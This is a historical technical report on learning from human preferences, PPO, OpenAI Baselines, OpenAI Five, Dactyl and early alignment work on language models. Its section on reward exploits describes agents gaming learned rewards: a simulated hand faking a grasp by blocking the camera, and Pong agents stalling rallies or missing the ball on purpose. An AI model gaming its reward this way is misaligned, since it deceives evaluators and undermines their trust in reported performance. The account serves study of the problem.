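"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) estimated that computing for an Atari run cost about $25, for one day on a rented machine with a single graphics processor. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, the paper concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

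That calculation applied to tasks a person could judge in a few seconds. Amodei told the technology news site The Register that the results were so far limited to very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*). He suggested that people might convey more in less time by giving feedback in language or pointing to the parts of the screen that showed good behavior.

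### How agents exploited the learned reward

Agents could still exploit a reward function that was learned rather than written by hand. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators could not judge depth from the flat image and approved, so the reward model learned to reward the illusion. More comparisons from the same camera angle might only have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

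In Pong, agents exploited the learned reward even without human error. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, using synthetic answers based on the true score. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Like the boat that circled in CoastRunners, they earned more reward this way than by trying to win.

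Leike and colleagues explain that when feedback stops early, the agent later reaches situations that no one has judged. If the reward model overestimates their value, the agent learns to seek them out. Continued feedback can correct this error, because a person who saw an endless rally could rate it lower. This was the main reason Christiano and colleagues recommended collecting comparisons throughout training.

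### Frozen reward models in Atari, 2018

In November 2018, researchers at DeepMind, with Geoffrey Irving and Amodei of OpenAI, published *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). They first trained agents to imitate an expert's games and then improved them with human comparisons. The imitation helped agents reach parts of a game that they would rarely find by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and was superhuman in two, Pong and Enduro.

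To test for exploits, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used each one to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the games than those trained alongside a changing model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

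The reward models tended to match the true score better over long stretches of play than over short ones, and Ibarz and colleagues thought that agents could exploit these small errors in timing. When comparisons continued during training, annotators could mark down a new trick once it became common. In these runs, the true score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, but the researchers found no lasting exploits. They concluded that continued human feedback was effective against reward exploits in Atari games, although most of their experiments used synthetic answers rather than human ones.

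These agents used a version of deep Q-learning (DQN) rather than a policy gradient method. DQN estimates the long-term value of each possible action and learns partly from stored experience. Since the reward model kept changing, the program recalculated the reward for stored steps each time it used them. Without demonstrations, this approach scored about 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 agents had scored 0, but only 3,000 in BeamRider, where they had scored 10,000. Neither approach was better overall, so learning from comparisons did not depend on policy gradient methods, including PPO.

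People were a weaker source of feedback than the synthetic program. The researchers estimated that people gave wrong answers 5 to 10 percent of the time, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. People also tried to encourage agents by favoring clips in which the agents seemed to be exploring. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and useless behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

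In Pong and Breakout, people gave more weight to hitting the ball than to scoring points. The agent could then earn reward by deliberately missing the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. More feedback of the same kind would not have corrected this, because the reward model reflected what people had preferred.

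## PPO and the OpenAI Baselines code, 2017

Christiano's team had trained its simulated robots with TRPO, which was reliable but awkward to program. In July 2017, a month after that work appeared, John Schulman and four colleagues at OpenAI published PPO as a simpler replacement. They also released code for it in the Baselines collection, which OpenAI had started in May. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that PPO had become its default reinforcement learning algorithm because it was easy to use and performed well.

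### Why a large update can ruin a policy

A policy gradient method estimates which way to change the policy, but not how far. Learning is very slow if the steps are too small, and if they are too large, noise overwhelms the signal or performance suddenly collapses.

An agent collects its own training data, so a bad update can also worsen the data it learns from next. If one oversized update makes a walking robot fall over immediately, the next batch of experience consists mostly of falls and contains little about how to walk. A network that classifies photographs can usually recover from a bad update, because the photographs stay the same and later batches correct the mistake.

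The advantage estimates also go out of date, because the agent calculated them from what happened under the old policy, in the situations that policy led to. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) analyzed this problem in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* using a surrogate objective, which stands in for the true expected reward and can be calculated from old data. To calculate it, a program multiplies each action's advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, then averages the results. If the change in the policy is small enough, raising the surrogate also raises the true expected reward, but it is hard to know how small the change has to be.

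### How TRPO limits each step

The 2015 paper proved a lower bound on the new policy's true reward:

true reward ≥ surrogate − C · KL_max

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For old probabilities p and new probabilities q, it is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all actions, and it is zero when the two sets are the same. KL_max is the largest KL divergence across all situations. If each update maximizes the right-hand side, the policy can never get worse.

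The guarantee permits only tiny policy changes because C is so large. C equals 4γA_max / (1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest possible advantage and γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count slightly less for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600. The deduction for a policy change with a KL divergence of 0.01 would then be 396, while an advantage of 1 at every step would add up to only 100 after discounting.

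TRPO gives up the strict guarantee. It maximizes the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence below a limit, which Schulman and colleagues set at 0.01. In the two-button game from the start of this report, this limit would let the probability of pressing right rise from 0.50 to about 0.57. The single update worked out there, from 0.50 to 0.62, has a KL divergence of 0.031 and would exceed it.

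Enforcing the limit takes several steps:

1. The program approximates the KL divergence with a quadratic formula. Its coefficients form a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter (adjustable number) in the network. TRPO's Atari network had 33,500 parameters, so the full matrix would have had more than 1.1 billion entries.
2. To avoid storing the matrix, the program uses a method called conjugate gradient, which finds a good direction by multiplying the matrix by a vector about ten times.
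3. It calculates the longest step in that direction that the approximation allows.
4. It checks the step against the actual surrogate and KL divergence, and shortens it until the surrogate improves and the limit holds. Without this check, training occasionally took a step that wrecked the policy.

Simulated robots trained with TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk, and the method reached reasonable scores on seven Atari games. It needed only modest extra computation, because the matrix calculations could use a tenth of the data. But Schulman, Wolski and colleagues called TRPO relatively complicated in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It was also incompatible with networks that contain random noise, or that share parameters between the policy and the value function, which estimates future reward. Sharing parameters is useful in Atari games, where both extract information from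 the same screen.

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same theoretical bound to derive a method for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### PPO's clipped objective

PPO also discourages large changes, but it needs only ordinary gradients. It starts from the same ratio as TRPO:

r_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

- **θ** stands for the policy network's parameters.
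- **s_t** and **a_t** are the situation and the action at step t.
- **π_θ(a_t | s_t)** is the probability of that action under the policy in training.
- **π_old(a_t | s_t)** is its probability under the policy that collected the data.
- **r_t(θ)** is the ratio of the two, not the reward. It equals 1 before the first update.

The surrogate is the average of r_t(θ) · Â_t, where Â_t is the estimated advantage. When the ratio r_t(θ) is 1, the surrogate has the same slope as in the basic policy gradient rule. But it does not limit how far the ratio can move from 1. If an action starts with a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage, its term keeps growing until the probability reaches 1 and the ratio reaches 10. Repeated steps on the same data could therefore make the agent almost certain to take an action that had only done well by chance.

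PPO replaces the surrogate with this objective:

L_CLIP(θ) = Ê_t [ min( r_t(θ) · Â_t , clip(r_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_t ) ]

Ê_t means the average over the steps in the batch. ε sets the clip range and is often 0.2. The clip function leaves a ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε unchanged and moves any other ratio to the nearer end of that range. The min function picks the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms.

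Suppose ε is 0.2 and a good action, with an advantage of +1, goes from a probability of 0.10 to 0.13. Its ratio is 1.3, so the unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2. The objective uses the smaller term, 1.2, and would still use 1.2 if the probability rose to 0.14. The action therefore contributes nothing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.12.

Training should lower the probability of a bad action, here one with an advantage of −1. If the probability falls from 0.10 to 0.07, the ratio is 0.7. The unclipped term is −0.7 and the clipped term is −0.8. The objective uses the smaller number, −0.8, so it gives no incentive to lower the probability below 0.08.

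Probabilities can also move the wrong way, because one network computes them for every situation and an update for one can affect another. The min function handles these cases:

| Advantage | Change in probability | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Term used | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.10 to 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No further push |
| +1 | 0.10 to 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Push back up |
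| −1 | 0.10 to 0.07 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No further push |
| −1 | 0.10 to 0.13 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Push back down |

With clipping alone, the slope would be zero in all four cases, and training would have no reason to undo the two mistakes.

Clipping removes the incentive to push the probability ratio further outside the clip range, but the ratio can still go there. Every ratio is 1 at the start of a round, so the first update is the same as without clipping, and its size depends on the optimizer's settings. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated humanoid and found that the largest ratios consistently went beyond the clip range, though the average KL divergence stayed small.

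### How PPO reuses its data

PPO makes many updates with each batch of experience, while a standard policy gradient method makes one and then discards the batch. In the 2017 Atari experiments, eight copies of a game ran for 128 steps each, giving 1,024 steps of data. The program split these into four groups of 256 and went through them three times, making 12 updates. It then set the old policy equal to the new one and collected fresh data. For simulated robots, it made 320 updates from every 2,048 steps.

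To estimate advantages, PPO uses the value function V. At each step it compares what happened with what V predicted:

δ_t = reward + γ · V(next situation) − V(current situation)

If V predicts 10 points both before and after a step, and the step earns 1 point, then δ_t is 1 + 9.9 − 10 = 0.9 with γ = 0.99. The advantage is δ_t plus the later values of δ, each multiplied by γλ once for every step of delay. With λ = 0.95, γλ is about 0.94, so a δ ten steps later counts a little over half as much as δ_t. This method is called generalized advantage estimation. According to TalkRL, both it and TRPO came from Schulman's Berkeley dissertation.

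The full training objective also has a term that makes V more accurate and, in the Atari experiments, a small entropy bonus.

### Tests on simulated robots and Atari games

Schulman and colleagues first tested different ways of limiting updates on seven simulated control tasks from Gym. They ran each version three times per task, for a million steps per run. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

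| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Fixed penalty on KL divergence, best setting | 0.72 |
| Adaptive penalty on KL divergence, best setting | 0.74 |

The version without a limit scored below zero because it did far worse than random on one task, Half-Cheetah. The other versions differed much less from each other, so having some limit mattered more than which one was used. The adaptive version doubled its penalty after an update that moved the policy too far and halved it after one that moved the policy too little. This penalty measured the distance from the policy just before the update, whereas the KL penalty in OpenAI's later language work measures the distance from the model at the start of training.

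PPO with a clip range of 0.2 also beat TRPO, A2C and other methods on almost all the control tasks. In a separate demonstration, it trained a simulated humanoid to run toward moving targets and get up off the ground while cubes hit it.

The Atari results were less one-sided. The researchers compared PPO on 49 games with A2C, which Christiano's team had used, and ACER, a more complicated method that stores old experience and learns from it again. PPO had the highest average score over the whole of training in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in 1. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games, PPO in 19 and A2C in 1, with one tie. PPO therefore tended to learn faster, but ACER more often finished ahead. PPO scored about 9,900 in Kangaroo, where A2C scored 45, but its 275 in Breakout was below A2C's 303 and ACER's 456.

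These results supported PPO as a good general choice, though not as the best algorithm for every task. It did well on both robots and games, and implementing it took only a few lines of changes to an ordinary policy gradient program.

### Why OpenAI published Baselines

OpenAI launched Baselines on May 24, 2017, with code for DeepMind's DQN and three variants. The collection grew out of an internal effort to reproduce published results. OpenAI (2017) explained that reinforcement learning scores are noisy, programs have many places for bugs, and papers often leave out necessary tricks. A researcher might therefore think a new algorithm was better when the older one it beat had been programmed badly.

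OpenAI staff looked at ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms and found that six had subtle bugs, which their authors confirmed. OpenAI's own DQN agent also had a bug. It played the underwater game Seaquest poorly because the program converted the screen to grayscale with the wrong weight for green, which made the fish disappear. The agent could still learn something, and the program ran without an error message.

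DeepMind's description of DQN was correct but could mislead programmers. Its instruction to "clip the error term" between −1 and 1 has two possible meanings, and under the more natural one, the agent learns nothing from its largest errors.

### PPO1, PPO2 and the changing scores

OpenAI added PPO to Baselines on July 20, 2017, under the name pposgd. On November 16 it renamed that version PPO1 and added PPO2. PPO1 ran several processes that exchanged data through MPI. PPO2 gathered observations from many copies of an environment into one batch, so that a graphics processor could compute all the actions together. PPO2 ran about three times as fast as PPO1 on Atari games. OpenAI later used PPO2 to train GPT-2 on human preferences.

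PPO2 also normalized the advantages and clipped changes in the value function. Stable Baselines' *PPO2*, the documentation for an independent offshoot of OpenAI's code, lists both as changes that OpenAI had not documented. Clipping the value changes makes the result depend on the scale of the rewards. A ratio of 1.2 means the same thing in every game, but a change of 0.2 points in a predicted value is large in a game worth 1 point and trivial in one worth 10,000.

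Later revisions changed the scores considerably. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) compares the original results with two later versions of PPO2:

| Version | Breakout | Pong | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PPO, July 2017 | 275 | 20.7 | 1,590 |
| PPO2, October 2018 | 114 | 13.7 | 1,299 |
| PPO2, January 2020 | 409 | 20.6 | 2,628 |

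Someone who compared a new algorithm with the October 2018 version could have mistaken that code's weakness for an improvement in the new algorithm. Baselines was meant to prevent this mistake. Average scores on simulated robots varied less, but those comparisons are less exact because the original experiments used an older version of the tasks.

A post on the ICLR Blog Track identifies 37 details needed to reproduce the final version of PPO in OpenAI Baselines, some of them missing from the 2017 paper. For Atari, the code replaces every reward with +1, 0 or −1, so the agent doesn't train on the score that researchers report. It also presses the fire button to start certain games, and nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI seemed to know where that step came from. OpenAI later acknowledged in its teaching course, Spinning Up, that papers leave out key design details and that widely used code can be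 hard to read. PPO for language models had the same problem. For *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) had to reconstruct often-overlooked details from OpenAI's 2019 code.

The last change to Baselines listed in the ICLR Blog Track was made on January 31, 2020. By then, other libraries, including the successor to Stable Baselines, were closely copying the PPO2 code in Baselines.

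### How much of PPO's gain came from clipping?

Some of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from coding details in Baselines. Engstrom and colleagues found nine changes in the Baselines version of PPO that the PPO paper omitted or barely described, and that the TRPO code used for comparison lacked. They tested four of these changes in all 16 combinations on two simulated robots, with five runs each. Three made a significant difference: rescaling rewards, shrinking the step size during training, and choosing the network's starting values differently.

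They then trained PPO without the extra changes and TRPO with similar ones. The changes affected reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did. The researchers concluded that the changes caused most of PPO's gain over TRPO.

The score of −0.39 in the original experiments came from removing any limit on the updates, whereas Engstrom and colleagues compared two ways of limiting them, so the results don't conflict. The ICLR Blog Track post argues that clipping is still worthwhile because it performs about as well as TRPO's method and takes less computation. It also cautions that findings from simulated robots may not hold for Atari games.

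### The people who wrote PPO and Baselines

The PPO paper has five authors: Schulman, Filip Wolski, Prafulla Dhariwal, Alec Radford and Oleg Klimov. *OpenAI Baselines* (Dhariwal, Hesse and colleagues, 2017) lists ten in alphabetical order: Dhariwal, Christopher Hesse, Klimov, Alex Nichol, Matthias Plappert, Radford, Schulman, Szymon Sidor, Yuhuai Wu and Peter Zhokhov. Another copy of the citation omits Zhokhov, which suggests OpenAI added the name later.

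Most of their known projects from that time involved games or robots. Klimov and Schulman had built Roboschool, the simulator used for the running humanoid. Wolski worked on hindsight experience replay, which OpenAI later used on its simulated robot arm. Plappert, Dhariwal and Sidor studied how random changes to a network's parameters could help agents explore. Wu had developed ACKTR, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes as a scalable form of TRPO. In 2018, Hesse and Nichol worked with Klimov and Schulman on a test of learning across levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog.

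None of the eleven people on the two lists co-wrote the June 2017 paper on human preferences. But Radford, who is on both lists, was already working on language. Radford had led the Amazon reviews project and a year later was lead author of the paper on OpenAI's first GPT model. Neither list gives each person's contribution, so Radford's presence shows that OpenAI's language and reinforcement learning researchers worked together in 2017, but not that anyone designed PPO with language in mind.

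## PPO at large scale: OpenAI Five and the Dactyl robot hand, 2017 to 2019

The experiments in the PPO paper were small, but by 2019 OpenAI was using PPO on more than a thousand graphics processors (GPUs) to train a system to play the team video game Dota 2. It had also trained a robot hand with the equivalent of thousands of years of simulated practice. In both projects, OpenAI was betting that a simple existing algorithm with far more computing power would achieve more than a new algorithm.

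### The one-on-one bot, 2017

Greg Brockman and Szymon Sidor described the start of the Dota project to Y Combinator in November 2017. They wanted a hard game because nobody could dispute whether a program had won. Brockman looked through a list of the most popular games on the streaming site Twitch. League of Legends was at the top, but unlike Dota 2, it did not run on Linux and had no interface for other programs.

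Their colleague Rafał Józefowicz spent about three months writing a bot by hand, as a set of rules for what to do in each situation. Jakub Pachocki then built a bot that used reinforcement learning. It took a week or two of engineering, started with no assumptions about the game, and beat the handwritten bot. The team also considered other policy gradient methods, Q-learning and evolutionary methods, but chose PPO because it was the first to make any progress, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). In August 2017, the bot beat professional players in one-on-one games at The International, Dota's annual championship.

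About ten people worked on the bot, and Sidor estimated that they had spent only a few person-weeks on what outsiders would call machine learning science and the rest of their time on engineering. Scaling up existing algorithms was usually the fastest way to improve, so a good engineer helped the team more than someone who spent months on "exotic models". Sidor thought the field did too little research on the limits of existing methods. He cited a Facebook project that had greatly sped up the training of an image classifier by fixing bugs and using much larger batches of data. Ilya Sutskever had taken a similar view in his email to Elon Musk that June.

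This belief in scale already applied to language. Brockman expected faster hardware to allow larger models with "qualitatively different behaviors". He cited OpenAI's model of Amazon reviews, which was trained only to predict the next character but learned to tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. A slightly smaller model had not learned to do this. OpenAI therefore already had a reason, apart from Dota, to think that larger language models might be worth building.

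Brockman also tried training a bot to imitate expert players from recorded games. It learned the weaving used in creep blocking, in which a player slows friendly soldiers ("creeps") by weaving in front of them, but it sometimes weaved when no creeps were nearby. Brockman concluded that it had copied the players' actions without their intent. A colleague then trained it further with reinforcement learning, after which it blocked better than anyone they had seen. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT in the same order, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning.

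### OpenAI Five

The full game has two teams of five players. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the other team's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's agent acted 7.5 times a second, so it took about 20,000 steps per game, whereas a game of chess usually lasts about 80 moves and a game of Go about 150. The agent had an average of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at each step, depending on the hero.

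OpenAI simplified the game by limiting the agent to 17 of the 117 heroes and removing items that let a player control several units at once. Handwritten rules determined which items the agent bought. The agent also received the state of the game as about 16,000 numbers rather than as screen images, because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed for training.

OpenAI Five used five copies of one network, each controlling one hero. The network had about 159 million parameters, most of them in an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. It learned mainly by self-play, playing 80 percent of its games against its current version and 20 percent against older ones.

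The team changed little in PPO itself. It kept the clip range of 0.2 from the best 2017 version but used far larger batches. Each update used 256 steps of play in the original Atari experiments and up to 2.9 million in OpenAI Five, more than 11,000 times as many. The team also gave up one of PPO's attractions, the repeated use of the same data. It aimed to use each piece of data about once, because in small tests of early training, using it two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

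The long games did not require a new algorithm either. At one stage, the team set the discount factor so that a reward three minutes away counted a little over a third as much as an immediate one. When they extended this horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes for a skilled agent, the agent won more often.

OpenAI Five began training on June 30, 2018, and had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute by the time it played the world champions in April 2019. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, so the total was about 6.7 × 10^22 operations. This counts only the GPUs that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30 percent of the cost. The separate GPUs that chose the agent's actions cost about as much, as did the CPUs that ran the games.

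### Changing the agent without starting again

During the ten-month training run, the game's publisher kept changing the rules, and the team kept changing the network and what it could observe. Restarting training after each change would have been too expensive, so the engineers developed a method they called "surgery" to alter the network while preserving its skill.

In a simple case, part of the network computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two observations, and an engineer wants to add a third, x₃, such as the time until a group of monsters next appears. If its weight w₃ starts at zero, neither y nor the agent's play changes. Training can then move w₃ away from zero if the observation is useful. Some changes, such as doubling the size of the LSTM, were harder. New weights of zero would have left the added units identical to each other, so the team used small random values instead.

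The team performed more than twenty successful surgeries. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training each time would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40, although in practice the team would have made fewer changes without surgery. Surgery also let the team move OpenAI Five to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before its most important match.

After that match, the team trained another agent, Rerun, from scratch, using the final code and rules. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, and Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five. So a fifth of the computing was enough to produce a better player once the engineers knew what to train and how. The result also showed a drawback of surgery, because the repeatedly altered agent had leveled off below the skill that a fresh one could reach.

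### The match and the public games

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. One match could not show how the system would handle unfamiliar strategies, so OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 percent. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human team quit. Without them, the system's win rate was 99.0 percent. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

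Rerun's batches were eight times as large as those in the baseline experiment and required about eight times as much hardware. The researchers had hoped that this would make training eight times as fast. In small-scale tests, agents trained with batches of that size reached a given skill level about 2.5 times as fast early in training, which meant using about three times as much computing to get to the same point. The researchers suspected that large batches would help more later on, when the agent was better and the problem harder.

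### Dactyl turns a block

Meanwhile, OpenAI's robotics team was training a system called Dactyl to control the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was hard to control. In Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, the task was to turn a block in the palm until it matched a target orientation. A new target then appeared, and the trial continued until the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets.

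The agent needed far too much practice to learn on a real hand, which was slow and often broke. A simulator was faster but inaccurate. For instance, it ignored the tendons that moved the real fingers and treated soft surfaces as rigid. An agent trained in one simulation would probably learn movements that worked only there.

The team used domain randomization, which trains the agent in many different simulations in the hope that it will also work in the real world. In each episode, the program multiplied friction by between 0.7 and 1.3, and the masses of the block and the hand's parts by between 0.5 and 1.5. It also changed gravity, delayed the agent's actions and pushed the block with small random forces. Like OpenAI Five, the agent had an LSTM, so it could use the first few seconds to work out how its current environment behaved. After five seconds, the researchers could tell from the LSTM's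 memory, with 80 percent accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

Randomization made training much longer. The agent learned to turn the block in simulation after about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization, which took 1.5 hours, but needed about 100 years and 50 hours with it. On the real hand, however, the agent trained with randomization reached a median of 13 targets across ten trials, while the one trained without it reached 0. The agent trained with randomization still did much better in simulation, where its median was 50, the maximum. When the system tracked the block with cameras instead of attached markers, the median on the real hand was 11.5.

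### The Rubik's Cube

The team then moved on to a Rubik's Cube, which is harder to simulate because its pieces rub, jam and give slightly. An existing program worked out the moves to solve it, and the hand had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

The researchers had spent months adjusting the random ranges for the block by hand. For the cube, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced automatic domain randomization, which works as follows:

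1. Training starts in a single simulation, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. The program picks one property, such as friction, and sets it to the highest or lowest value allowed so far.
3. It tests the agent there 240 times and averages the number of goals it reaches.
4. If the average is at least 20, the program widens the range a little. If it is 10 or lower, the program narrows it.

Repeating this for every property makes the simulations more varied as the agent improves. In an equally long comparison on the block task, an agent trained this way reached a median of 11.5 targets on the real hand, while one trained with the old ranges reached 1. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because nobody had adjusted the old ranges for changes to the robot. After those changes, the 2018 agent's median fell from 13 to 2.

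The best agent trained for several months and accumulated about 13,000 years of experience. Its policy network had about 14 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as OpenAI Five's, but it trained on slightly larger batches of about 3.3 million steps. Akkaya and colleagues give no compute total that can be compared with OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI tested the robot hand ten times on a hard Rubik's Cube scramble that required 43 moves: 26 face turns and 17 flips. The hand solved it in 2 of the 10 trials and got at least halfway in 6. One failed trial ended a single move short. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the system relied on cameras alone, the hand got halfway in 2 trials and never finished.

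The Rubik's Cube results only partly support the bet on scale. An agent trained with automatic randomization for two weeks, at a quarter of the usual scale, averaged 3.8 moves on the same scramble, while the best agent, trained for months at full scale, averaged 26.8. But an agent also trained for two weeks, with the old randomization, averaged 1.8. The team kept PPO as its learning algorithm but had to invent a new way of choosing what the agent practiced on.

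### What the two projects shared

Both teams used PPO and added smaller rewards for progress to the reward for reaching the goal. Both also used a training system called Rapid, which gathered experience on many machines and sent it to a group of GPUs. Andrychowicz and colleagues used OpenAI Five's version of PPO "without any modifications" to turn the block, and found that it needed little tuning. Their agent trained on 8 GPUs, while *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five used 256 GPUs and 128,000 processors early in its training. The numbers below cover all ten months of OpenAI Five's training.

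| | OpenAI Five | Block, 2018 | Rubik's Cube, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 180 days over 10 months | About 50 hours | Several months |
| GPUs updating the network | 480 to 1,536 | 8 | 64 |
| Processor cores running simulations | 80,000 to 172,800 | 6,144 | 29,440 |
| Simulated experience | About 40,000 years | About 100 years | About 13,000 years |
| LSTM units in the final policy | 4,096 | 512 | 1,024 |

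The projects shared code but few people. Józefowicz, Pachocki, Sidor and Jonas Schneider signed both the block paper, which has 16 authors, and the Dota paper, which has 25. Pachocki and Sidor had written the first version of Rapid. The robotics team's later Rubik's Cube paper shared only Schneider with the Dota paper. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics team, did not sign the Dota paper, and Brockman and Sutskever signed it but neither robotics paper.

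Both teams concluded that existing methods could do more than many researchers thought. The robotics team wrote in 2018 that its results contradicted a common belief that current reinforcement learning could not solve complex problems on real robots. The Dota team attributed its success mainly to using more computing power for larger batches and longer training, and expected scale to matter even more as tasks got harder. It also found that small losses in data quality, such as training on experience a few minutes old, slowed learning severely.

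### What could carry over to language models

These projects gave OpenAI good reason to trust PPO on new problems. With the same clip range, the algorithm had worked for controlling both Dota heroes and a robot hand, using networks of very different sizes. But neither project showed that PPO was the best choice, even for its own task. The Dota team could not practically test every part of such a large system, and left many details unchanged "for historical reasons".

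OpenAI's staff had also learned to run and repair training jobs that lasted for months. Some of this work already involved people outside the two teams. The Dota agent used fast GPU code from a library by Scott Gray, Alec Radford and Durk Kingma, and Radford was by then leading the work on GPT. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei wrote a 2018 paper on large batches with the Dota team, and in 2020 Kaplan and McCandlish led OpenAI's study of how language models improve with scale. The Dota paper also thanks Radford and Paul Christiano for unspecified technical discussions. Rapid itself mattered less to the 2019 experiments on GPT-2, which used the simpler PPO2 code from Baselines.

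Berner and colleagues expected their method to work on other contests between two teams, as long as engineers could run hundreds of thousands of copies in parallel. The game or simulator would then supply both the experience and the score. Language models had no equivalent simulator. They could write any number of answers, but no program in 2019 could reliably identify the ones people would find good. Dactyl's block simulations produced about two years of experience an hour, while a contractor in Christiano's 2017 experiments could compare about 1,000 pairs of short clips an hour.

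Zaremba later doubted the approach even for robots. In 2021, after OpenAI had closed the robotics team, he said on a podcast that the team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data generated by its own agents. He now believed that pretraining provided "IQ points" 100 times more cheaply, VentureBeat reported. On that view, scale still mattered, but existing text and code were a better source of data than simulated practice.

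Bob McGrew, who helped lead the Rubik's Cube project and later became OpenAI's head of research, drew a more direct connection in 2025. He said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that some of the team's ideas in robotics "later played into large language models." He did not name the ideas, so he could have meant PPO, large training runs or something else. In the same interview, he listed transformers (the network design used in GPT), larger-scale pretraining and reasoning as the fundamental concepts behind increasingly intelligent models.

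## Why OpenAI's safety researchers turned to language, 2018 to 2019

Paul Christiano tried to apply human feedback to language models within months of the backflip experiment. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls building a prototype with Alec Radford in mid-2017, using LSTM networks like the one in OpenAI Five. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. He hoped to finish a proper version in the first half of 2018, but it took until 2019.

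Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at Google Brain on neural networks that prove theorems, joined OpenAI in mid-2017. Christiano recalls that Irving was even more convinced than he was that language was the most important area to study. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models.

This team was part of OpenAI's safety group. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), recorded while the work was under way, Irving said the group wanted to learn a model of what people want and train agents to perform well according to that model. To do this, the group had to solve the machine learning problems, find good ways to question people, and make the method work for agents more capable than their supervisors. Questioning people well required expertise that OpenAI's engineers lacked, and in a 2018 talk Amanda Askell urged social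 scientists to help.

Eight people wrote the group's first paper on language models, in September 2019: Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Radford, Amodei, Christiano and Irving. Amodei, Brown and Christiano had also co-written the 2017 paper on human preferences. Of the eight, only Radford had co-written the PPO paper or been listed as a Baselines author.

### Goals that people express in words

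Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues argued in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that tasks with complex goals are likely to involve language, because people express much of what they value in words. A person can tell from a short clip whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but not whether it is honest. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives "don't lie" as an example of a rule that researchers could include in training once the agent used language.

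The other reason was that people cannot judge some tasks unaided. Irving said on the podcast that he was bad at gymnastics but could still recognize a graceful flip. But he might miss a flaw in a plausible answer to a hard question, and training on his approval would then reward the flaw. In 2018 the group published two proposals for this problem, debate and amplification, which both require models that can discuss their answers.

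### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue in front of a human judge. Both agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and each agent learns to win.

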